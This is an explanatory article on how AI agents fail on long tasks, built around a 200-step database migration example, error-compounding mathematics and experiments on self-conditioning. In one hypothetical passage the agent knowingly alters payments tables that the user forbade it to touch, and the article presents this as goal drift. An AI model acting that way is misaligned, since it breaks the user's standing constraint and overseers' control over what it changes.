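# Long-horizon robustness of AI agents: plans, internal state and goals

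## Robustness in image classifiers and in agents

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers prepared it for. Most technical definitions come from research on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label, such as "cat" or "truck". An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool, reading the result and choosing again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Long-horizon robustness is the ability of such an agent to bring a long task to a proper end, which requires it to repair its plan when conditions change, keep an accurate record of what it has done, and hold to the goal and rules its users gave it.

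The definitions of robustness from image research concern disturbed inputs, which agents also encounter. But an agent can also go wrong when every input it receives is clean and ordinary, and the classic tests do not measure that.

### Three classic definitions

Call the classifier $f$, an image $x$, its correct label $y$, and the source of images and labels $D$. The strictest definition concerns the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as an expected maximum:

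$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes an attacker may make. For images, $S$ often contains every change that moves no pixel's colour values by more than a small fixed amount. For example, an attacker shifts the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to see, and the network labels it a truck.

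The formula also suggests a defence, called adversarial training. For each training image, a search changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back whenever they leave $S$. The network then trains on the attacked image. If the maximum loss is small, no change within $S$ can fool the model, though in practice this depends on the search having found something close to the maximum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 models tested with a limit on the change to each pixel. The most robust of these reaches 75.28% under a standardised set of four attacks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Worst-case robustness has improved a good deal over nearly a decade of work, but it still lowers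 accuracy on unaltered images, where that model scores 93.6% and the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%.

Fog and camera shake have no intent behind them, and for these an average makes more sense than a maximum. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took a set $C$ of corruptions $c$ and measured accuracy over all of them. In terms of error, the quantity is

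$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) \neq y\big)\Big]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, such as computer-generated fog, at five levels of severity to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. A model's score is the average of 15 ratios, each its errors on one corruption divided by those of AlexNet, an early deep network, and expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet. The improvement was larger on clean images, where ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption adds to the clean error rate, they found negligible improvement in robustness from one generation of networks to the next.

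ImageNet-C is now a weaker test of how networks handle unfamiliar inputs, because they train on images collected from the whole web, where blur and compression damage are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to such models and that scores on the benchmark have levelled off. They built six artificial distortions to replace the ImageNet-C corruptions.

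Distribution shift, the subject of the third definition, needs no damage to the image at all: the test data simply come from somewhere else. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe data as a mixture of domains $d$, such as hospitals, each with its own distribution $P_d$. Training and test data mix the domains with different weights $q_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

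Robustness is then accuracy on the test mixture, $P_{(x,y)\sim P^{\text{test}}}(f(x)=y)$, for a classifier that learned from the training mixture. In Koh and colleagues' tumour example, a classifier trained on tissue images from some hospitals reached 93.2% on further images from the same hospitals and 70.3% on images from a new one. Part of that gap may reflect harder images at the new hospital, so where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues prefer to keep the test images fixed and vary only the training data. On wildlife camera photographs, a score that gives rare and common species equal weight fell from 47.0 for cameras seen in training to 31.0 for cameras that were not. Three training methods designed for such shifts mostly failed to improve on ordinary training. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models can stay accurate on corrupted images and still fail on a new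 dataset, so even for classifiers robustness is several properties, and a model may have one without the others.

For agents, the similarities between the three definitions matter more than the differences. Each applies to one answer to one image, and in each the disturbance leaves the correct label unchanged, so a truck in fog is still a truck. Li and colleagues assume for their own test that the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation of label to input, $P(Y|X)$, does not. Under that assumption, a disturbance should ideally leave the classifier's answer unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness, the probability that $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$ for a small change $\varepsilon$. This measure does not use the correct label, so an unchanged answer counts as robust even when it is wrong.

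### The agent loop

Suppose a company has an agent move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each batch of 1,000, the agent reads the records, converts them to the new format, writes them, checks them and logs the result. With five steps for each of 40 batches, the task takes 200 steps. The user tells the agent at the start never to alter the payments tables. A rule like this, which the user gives once and which applies for the whole task, is a standing constraint.

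*ReAct* (2022), which introduced a method of having language models alternate written reasoning with actions, describes the loop compactly. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, for instance the rows that a query returns, and takes an action $a_t$. It chooses the action by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

is the history of everything observed and done so far. *ReAcTree* (2025) makes two more ingredients explicit. The action comes from $p_{LLM}(\cdot \mid P, g, c_t)$, a language model that also reads an initial prompt $P$ and a goal $g$ in ordinary language. An action may be a written thought. It brings no new observation, but its text joins the history, and so it can influence every later step.

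The software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and manages the history is called the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, also includes in the harness the logic for retries and the reading and writing of stored memory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* instead uses "harness" as another name for the agent itself. Every test of an agent tests a model inside a particular harness. Distinguishing the two is useful because *The Horizon Gap* reports that the harness limits how long a task an agent can complete more often than the model does.

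The context is the text that the model can read when it chooses its next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) included when sampling from the model. The formula separates the goal $g$ from the history $c_t$, but in most harnesses both reach the model as text in the same limited space, as does the rule about the payments tables. When a long run fills that space, the harness can replace older parts of the history with a short summary, which is called compaction. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) describes a version for Anthropic's software in which one command has the history summarised once the conversation has grown too large. The model then acts on a shortened version of $c_t$ and can no longer see what the summary left out, unless the agent has stored it elsewhere.

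A long task is therefore different from a long context. A task's horizon is its length, which researchers measure either in necessary steps, as Chen and colleagues do, or in the time a skilled human would need. The migration has a horizon of 200 steps no matter which model attempts it, but one harness might fit all 200 into a single context while another might compact the context five times.

The goal is the end state that the user assigned, here a complete and correct copy of the customer records with the payments tables untouched. The plan is the agent's choice of steps and their order, here forty batches of five steps each, in ascending order of customer number. Internal state is whatever the agent carries forward about the task in its context, notes or stored memory, including the beliefs that these express. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an accurate state contains the requirements,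 the actions completed, the files and other products so far, and the facts discovered along the way. In the migration, it would include the number of the last batch checked and any records that still need attention. According to the same paper, agents usually execute the task and track its state in the same context, so tracking gets harder as the history grows.

### Four differences

The images in ImageNet-C are fixed in advance, so a classifier's labels can't change what it sees next. An agent's actions, however, partly determine its later inputs. If it writes telephone numbers in the wrong format in batch 2, it will see that format whenever it checks the new database, where it now looks like the intended one. The agent has caused its own distribution shift. This problem predates language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010)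 pointed out that sequential prediction violates the assumption, made in most statistical learning, that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that ignoring this leads to poor results in theory and in practice. In one of its test problems, a learner steered a car in a racing game by imitating a human driver. A small steering error takes the car to a part of the road where a good driver rarely goes, so the learner has few examples to imitate there.

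The perturbation tests used on image classifiers can also be useful inside an agent's interaction loop. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applies three types of disturbance at four points of the interaction, giving 12 families, to tasks from two existing agent benchmarks. Performance fell consistently, and where the disturbance was applied mattered more than its type. The agents rarely questioned an altered input and frequently passed on corrupted information without checking it, which is direct evidence that an error can spread through a run. But the experimenter introduces the errors in this design, whereas agents can also make errors without any outside disturbance.

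An agent's errors can also persist. A wrong entry in the new database stays there until someone corrects it, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect how it labels the next. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that the future behaviour of a persistent agent depends on its task records, its permissions and credentials, and the effects it has already had on outside systems. The agent can undo some of these effects. If it finds the bad telephone numbers when it checks a batch in step four, it can convert them again and carry on. This is recovery, which means noticing an error or a changed situation and returning to a state from which the task can still succeed. The agent cannot recover from other effects, such as a notice sent to a thousand customers with the wrong account number. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) observes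 that failures become harder to reverse once agents act in workspaces instead of answering questions. Judging a run therefore requires knowing how soon the agent caught its errors and whether it could still undo them, as well as how many it made.

Accuracy per step is a poor measure of an agent's success, which is judged over a whole run, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish. A classifier that gets 199 of 200 labels right has an accuracy of 99.5%, but the migration fails if 199 steps are correct and the other is a deletion in the payments tables. An agent may also take a dozen wrong steps, repair them all and deliver a perfect copy.

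A run can also fail without containing any step that looks wrong by itself. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have failed. They also want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, as well as incorrect outcomes. This makes measurement considerably more work. A tester can score a classifier with a list of labels, but judging an agent's run requires a criterion for the end result and a record of how the agent got there. The tester also needs several runs of the same task, because one success proves little about the next attempt.

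The most important difference is that a classifier should give the same answer in fog as in sunshine, while an agent should adapt its actions to what it observes. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that weather, a detour or a new obstacle can invalidate an earlier plan, and the agent then has to replan quickly or fall back on something safe. In the notation of the image literature, the correct label has changed, so the invariance $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$ is an error.

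An agent's internal state and plan should change with circumstances, but its goal should change only when someone with the authority to change it does so. The state should reflect every event and nothing else. The plan should follow from the state and the goal, and should change when either does. If the company's database administrator tells the agent at step 90 to leave out closed accounts, the goal has properly changed. If the agent drops closed accounts because they slow it down, it has failed, even though the resulting set of records is the same. This failure is an example of goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour departs from its assigned goal during a run without an authorised change.

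Chen and colleagues combine goal and plan in one term, coherence, meaning that actions stay consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan". A plan should evolve, but this definition leaves open who may change the goal. That question is particularly hard for a language model because it receives facts and instructions as the same kind of text in the same context. Pan and colleagues would take the decision away from the model by writing down the agent's permitted tools, its prohibited actions and the conditions under which it must stop or ask, and enforcing these through permissions that the agent cannot waive.

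### Three failures without a bad input

The migration can fail in its plan, its state or its goal, and no input need be noisy, hostile or strange.

A failure of plan might begin at step 101, when half the batches are done and the agent reads an overview of the old database. Its dates, which are accurate, show that customers have kept changing their addresses, including some in batches the agent has already copied. The original plan visits each batch once, so it now needs a final pass to pick up the changes. The agent records this fact correctly in its log, so its state is sound, and it is still working towards a complete and correct copy. But it continues with batches 21 and 22 as planned and finishes on schedule, leaving several hundred old addresses in the new database. The agent's only error is that it keeps its output the same when its input changes, which is the behaviour wanted from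 a robust classifier.

The migration example shows a failure of state. In batch 9, the agent found twelve records that shared e-mail addresses with other customers, and it sensibly set them aside to sort out at the end. After batch 24, at step 120, the context is nearly full and the harness compacts the history. The summary records that batches 1 to 24 are copied and checked but omits the twelve records. From then on, the agent follows a good plan towards the right goal with a false picture of its own work, even though every observation it received was true when it arrived. At step 200, it reports that the migration is complete.

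The failure of goal comes at step 173. The new database rejects batch 35 because the payments tables still list those customers under their old numbers. The error message is ordinary and correct, and changing the numbers in the payments tables would let the records through. The standing constraint that forbids this change is in the context, word for word, and the agent's account of its progress is accurate. The agent changes the numbers anyway, and the batch goes in. It could have set the batch aside or asked what to do. If the administrator had lifted the constraint at step 170, the same action would have been correct, so inspecting the action alone cannot show whether the agent failed.

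The cause can be just as hard to identify from outside. If compaction had removed the rule from the context before step 173, an observer would see the same change to the same table, but the fault would lie in the agent's state, and a better summary might prevent it. A better summary would not help if the rule were still in the context. A simple check at the end would not distinguish these cases either. Counting the customers in the new database would reveal the twelve missing records, but not the outdated addresses or the altered payments tables.

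## What theory predicts about errors over many steps

The migration of customer records takes 200 steps, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will make two errors on average. Those errors might ruin the copy or only delay it by a few minutes, depending on whether the agent can repair them and whether they lead to further errors. Several simple mathematical models of these possibilities predict how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. None describes a real agent accurately, but each rests on an assumption that experiments can test.

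### Independent steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of completing $t$ steps is

$$S(t) = p^t$$

The horizon at a success rate $s$ is the number of steps at which $p^t$ has fallen to $s$. Taking logarithms of $p^t = s$ gives $t \ln p = \ln s$, and so

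$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from the same two assumptions, that every step has the same independent chance of being correct and that the agent does not correct its own errors. With $p = 0.99$, the horizon is about 69 steps at a 50% success rate and 22 steps at 80%. With $p = 0.999$, it is about 693 steps at 50%. An agent with $p = 0.99$ would complete the 200-step migration 13% of the time, and one with $p = 0.999$ would complete it 82% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one error in 20,000 steps.

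For small error rates, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lifts the 50% horizon from 69 to 138 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that returns can appear to diminish on short tests while the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

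The same arithmetic makes short tests poor predictors of performance on long tasks. If an agent makes five errors in 1,000 test steps, the best estimate of its 50% horizon is 138 steps, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate corresponds to horizons from about 60 to more than 400 steps.

An experiment can test whether step accuracy is constant. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the agent updates its previous state correctly, even when that state was already wrong. This separates new errors from inherited ones. Accuracy measured this way should be as high at step 200 as at step 1 under the model's assumption of constant accuracy, but in their experiments it fell during the run.

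### Human time instead of steps

Many tasks have no natural unit of work. For example, an agent might write a batch of records with one command or fifty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measures a task by how long it takes a human and asks how the chance of success declines as that time increases.

The hazard rate, $\lambda$, is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose it is constant. An agent that has survived to time $t$ then gets through a further short interval $dt$ with probability $1 - \lambda\,dt$, which gives

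$$S(t+dt) = S(t)(1-\lambda\,dt), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S, \qquad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Success halves over every interval of length $T_{50} = \ln 2/\lambda$, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves over its half-life. The 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. For any other success rate $s$,

$$\frac{T_s}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

For $s = 0.8$ the ratio is 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three consecutive stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, have a joint chance of $0.8^3 = 0.512$, or about half. This is the same $p^t$ model, with $t$ measured in minutes of human time instead of steps.

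Ord compared this prediction with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks for which the human completion time is known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model also predicts that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. By the same reasoning, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

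These predictions require the hazard to be constant within each task and the same across tasks. Ord notes in a footnote that some tasks are probably easier per minute than others, and that averaging over them changes the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and three hours on the rest. It completes 46% of one-hour tasks. With a constant, shared hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, to 21%, but the agent completes 32% of two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall with length, although it is constant within each task, because most of the agent's successes come from the easier group, whose success rate declines more slowly.

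Ord has since withdrawn the constant-hazard hypothesis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes that the hazard within a task can be inferred from success rates on tasks of different lengths. Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, many times each. In the migration, a tester could stop the agent after 10, 20 or all 40 batches. If the agent gets through 10 batches without a failure in 90% of runs, a constant hazard would mean that it gets through 20 in 81% of runs and 40 in 66%.

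### Recovery and irreversible errors

Both models so far treat the first error as fatal. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. Only the unrepaired errors ruin the task, so the effective failure rate is $e(1-r)$ and the horizon becomes

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln\big(1-e(1-r)\big)}$$

An agent that makes errors on 2% of its steps and never repairs them has a 50% horizon of about 34 steps, meaning it completes about half of tasks that long. If it repairs nine in ten errors, its rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.2% and its horizon rises to about 346 steps. It still makes an average of four errors in a 200-step migration, but it completes 67% of these migrations instead of 2%.

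The calculation assumes that repairs are instant and require no extra steps. If every repair took five additional steps, the horizon would fall only from 346 to about 320 steps of useful work. Delay in noticing errors could do more harm, because an agent that notices the wrong telephone format after 30 batches has far more to convert than one that notices it after the first.

An agent can recover well from errors and still show a constant hazard, provided its chance of repairing an error stays the same throughout the task. For example, an agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs nine in ten has the same success curve as one that makes errors on 0.2% and repairs none. This complicates Ord's conclusion that the good fit of a constant hazard is indirect evidence that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". A tester can measure recovery directly by planting a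 known error at different points in a run and recording how often, and how soon, the agent repairs it.

Some errors allow no repair. If a share $q$ of errors is irreversible, and the agent repairs a share $r$ of the others, the effective failure rate is

$$e\big[q + (1-q)(1-r)\big]$$

For an agent that errs on 2% of its steps, the results are as follows.

| Irreversible errors | Repair of the other errors | Effective failure rate per step | 50% horizon in steps | Success over 200 steps |
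|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | 34 | 2% |
| None | Nine in ten | 0.2% | 346 | 67% |
| One in twenty | Nine in ten | 0.29% | 239 | 56% |
| One in twenty | All | 0.1% | 693 | 82% |

If one in twenty errors is irreversible, the 50% horizon cannot exceed 693 steps, even if the agent repairs all the others. To raise that limit, the agent must make fewer irreversible errors, by checking its work before it acts or choosing reversible actions. In the migration, it could save its notices to customers as drafts for someone to approve. Halving the share of irreversible errors would double the limit to about 1,386 steps.

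Whether an error is reversible can also depend on when the agent finds it. A wrong address is easy to correct while the old database is still running, but perhaps impossible to correct once the company has deleted that database. Estimating $q$ for a real task therefore requires both a list of dangerous actions and a record of how long errors went unnoticed.

### When errors lead to more errors

In the models above, an error never makes the next step harder. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, drops this assumption. Suppose a learner has trained only on situations the expert encountered, and in those situations it departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Each of the task's $T$ steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1. As with the car in the racing game, one mistake can take the learner into a situation the expert never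 encountered, where it could be much less accurate.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. A learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ per step makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. With an error rate of 0.1%, the average loss is about 19 steps in a task of 200 steps and about 71 in a task of 400, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average losses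 would be 0.2 and 0.4 steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell) cites a case that resembles a language model reading its own output. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but when it runs alone, it has to use its own previous prediction. With a training error rate of 0.1%, the paper's formula gives nearly 18 expected mistakes in a sequence of 200 items, compared with 0.2 if someone corrected each item before the next prediction.

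The same paper gives a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough cycles, the training data include the situations that follow from the learner's own mistakes.

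If $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task, assuming the expert takes over right after it. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with $T$. If even the expert could not recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without additional assumptions no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert while it learns. The linear result therefore depends on a task that allows recovery as well as on the right training data.

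Robotics researchers also use a cruder method, in which a robot carries out several actions for each decision. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that this leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. An agent could likewise migrate ten batches with one script, but it would see nothing until the script had finished, so it would be less able to react.

These bounds describe worst cases, and they apply only loosely to language models. A model learns partly by imitating human-written text, but developers also train agents on the agents' own attempts at tasks, which exposes them to some of their own mistakes. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how strongly errors lead to further errors. A tester can give an agent the same step after a correct history and after one containing errors, then compare its accuracy.

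### The objection that this is only distribution shift

Long-horizon robustness may not need a theory of its own if agents fail because their own mistakes lead them into unfamiliar situations. That would be distribution shift, which researchers have studied in classifiers for years, except that the agent causes the shift. The imitation-learning results support this view. In those results, errors grow quadratically with the number of steps because the training data lacks the situations that the agent's mistakes lead to. Adding those situations makes the growth linear where recovery is possible.

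An agent can fail at long tasks even without distribution shift, however. In the $p^t$ model, the agent is as accurate at the last step as at the first, yet with 99% step accuracy it fails in 87% of 200-step migrations. Users of a classifier seldom need 200 correct labels in a row, but if they did, a classifier with the same accuracy would fail just as often.

Better training coverage of unusual situations also can't make an irreversible action reversible. An agent that has trained on many wrongly addressed notices may send fewer of them, but it still can't take back one it has sent. The size of $u$ depends largely on the task and the agent's permissions.

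An agent can also make errors because its context is missing information, even though that context may look entirely familiar. When compaction removed the twelve unresolved records from the migration agent's history, the remaining context could have been identical to that of a run with no unresolved records. The correct action is to return to the records in the first case and to finish in the second. Training on such contexts could not teach the agent to choose correctly in both cases unless it learned to check the database again.

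The term "distribution shift" is more useful when limited to shift caused by the agent's own earlier errors, because that explanation can be tested. If such shift fully explains errors late in a run, replacing a flawed history with a correct one of the same length should restore the agent's early accuracy. Any loss that remains must have another cause. A broader definition would cover almost any failure, since no long history exactly repeats one from training, and it would not help anyone choose between more training data and a better summary.

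### Planning when consequences are uncertain

Imitation learning compares an agent with an expert. Planning theory instead calculates the best actions directly, usually from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions available in them, a reward for each transition, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities usually come from limited data, and the best plan can be very sensitive to errors in them, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

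A robust MDP replaces each estimated probability distribution with a set of plausible ones. Suppose the migration agent can write a batch with a fast tool or a slow one. The fast tool corrupts an estimated 2% of batches, but the data are compatible with any rate from 1% to 6%. The slow tool corrupts an estimated 3%, with a range of 2.5% to 3.5%. If only corruption matters, an ordinary planner chooses the fast tool, while a robust planner compares the worst cases, 6% and 3.5%, and chooses the slow one.

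Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed how to extend this comparison to a whole sequence of decisions. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of plausible distributions after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r$ the reward. The best guaranteed value from step $n$ onwards is

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big]$$

The planner works backwards from the last step. For each action, it finds the distribution of outcomes that would be worst for it, then chooses the action whose worst case is best. Like the definition of robustness that Mądry and colleagues give for images, this method optimises against a worst case, but the uncertainty is about the consequences of actions rather than the pixels of an input. Robustness here also allows the output to change, because the solution specifies an action for every state and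 the planner takes the one for its current state.

This method requires a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action must not restrict which distributions are possible for others. With suitable sets of distributions, the calculation takes little more computing than ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui report that in a route-planning example their robust strategy gave a much shorter worst-case expected travel time, even with a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty.

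The condition fails when one unknown fact affects many steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which. In the worst case, a policy that ignores the past can do no better than toss a coin at every visit. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, observes the result and chooses correctly from then on. If each reward counts for 10% less for every step of delay, Grand-Clément's formulas give a worst-case value of about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. Software agents are often in this position. For instance, an agent may discover at step 10 that a tool silently drops accented letters and need to remember this at step 150.

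Robust MDPs offer a fairly complete account of a robust plan, but they assume the agent has the correct state and goal, which a long task can also corrupt. In Iyengar's model the planner always knows the current state. The agent in the migration has only its context and notes, and after the faulty compaction even a perfect policy would end the task too early. Versions for partly observed states exist, but their standard form assumes that the planner remembers everything it has observed and draws correct conclusions from it. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model with a compacted history.

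The reward in these models is also fixed from outside. Grand-Clément treats uncertain rewards as an extension and finds them somewhat easier to handle than uncertain transitions. With uncertain rewards, the planner does not know exactly how much an outcome is worth, but it still maximises whatever reward it receives and cannot drift towards another. The extension therefore does not cover an agent that knows the payments tables are off limits and changes them anyway. To test whether a real agent also keeps to its assigned goal, an experimenter has to know that goal and the true state at each point of a run, and compare them with what the agent reports and does.

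## Experiments on internal state

An agent's internal state can go wrong in at least two ways. The context may still contain one of the agent's earlier mistakes, which the agent rereads at each later step, or it may have lost something the agent once knew, such as the rule about the payments tables. Experimenters can study both cases by building their own tasks, because they then know the correct state after every step and can rewrite or delete parts of the agent's history to see what changes.

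### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total.

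In one of the dictionaries, "alarm" has the value 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. Three turns with these words would go as follows, first without errors and then with an error in turn 2.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total with a slip in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 0 + 88 = 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 88 − 31 = 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | 57 − 64 = −7 | 67 − 64 = 3 |

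Turn accuracy counts turn 3 as correct because 3 is the correct update of 67. Task accuracy requires every turn so far to be correct, so the run fails from turn 2 onwards.

Sinha and colleagues tested two open-weight model families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest models were nearly perfect in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Under the $p^t$ model, 50% task accuracy at 15 turns corresponds to 95.5% accuracy in every turn. Qwen3-32B started well above that, so its turn accuracy must have declined during the run, and the measurements confirm this.

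Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when each turn required only a lookup or only an addition, with no running total to maintain. Accuracy declined slowly when the model was given each number directly and added it to a running total, and faster in the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty keeping a state up to date while also looking things up. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that smaller models lack.

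### Errors that stay in the context

Turn accuracy might decline because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that contained wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any loss since turn 1 must come from context length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, length can't explain the difference, because the histories are equally long.

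Even with a perfectly correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their own mistakes can't account for the whole decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further with every increase in the share of errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own earlier errors in the context.

Increasing model size reduced only one of the two effects. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got steadily worse as the share of errors in that history increased.

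Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn. The models are trained mostly to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong totals may well continue with another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents built on small models, which repeat a tool call that has just failed. It relates this to an earlier finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to produce it again.

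### Why thinking models escaped

Thinking models write out their reasoning before each answer, and developers train them to do so by rewarding correct results. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with the thinking versions of Qwen3, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Gemma3 models told to think step by step remained susceptible to earlier errors, so reasoning alone does not explain this result.

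Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training on results may weaken the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Removing old reasoning from the history may also make each turn less dependent on earlier turns. When they read the models' reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

That observation limits how far the result applies. All the earlier words stay in the context, so a model could in principle recompute the total without relying on its previous replies. Likewise, an agent in the customer-record migration could recount the rows in the new database. But it could not reconstruct an instruction the administrator gave at step 90 if its only record of that instruction were wrong.

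Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to check the previous total in every turn improved the accuracy of Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works because the task requires only the last total and the next word. If a run began with a standing constraint, the model would soon stop seeing it.

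Clearing errors from the history has a further drawback in tasks that change something outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers demonstrated self-conditioning with edited histories and no environment, so the error existed only in the text. If the migration agent has written telephone numbers in the wrong format, deleting the error from its context doesn't correct the database. As the paper's title indicates, an agent can then do worse with the cleaned history than with the original.

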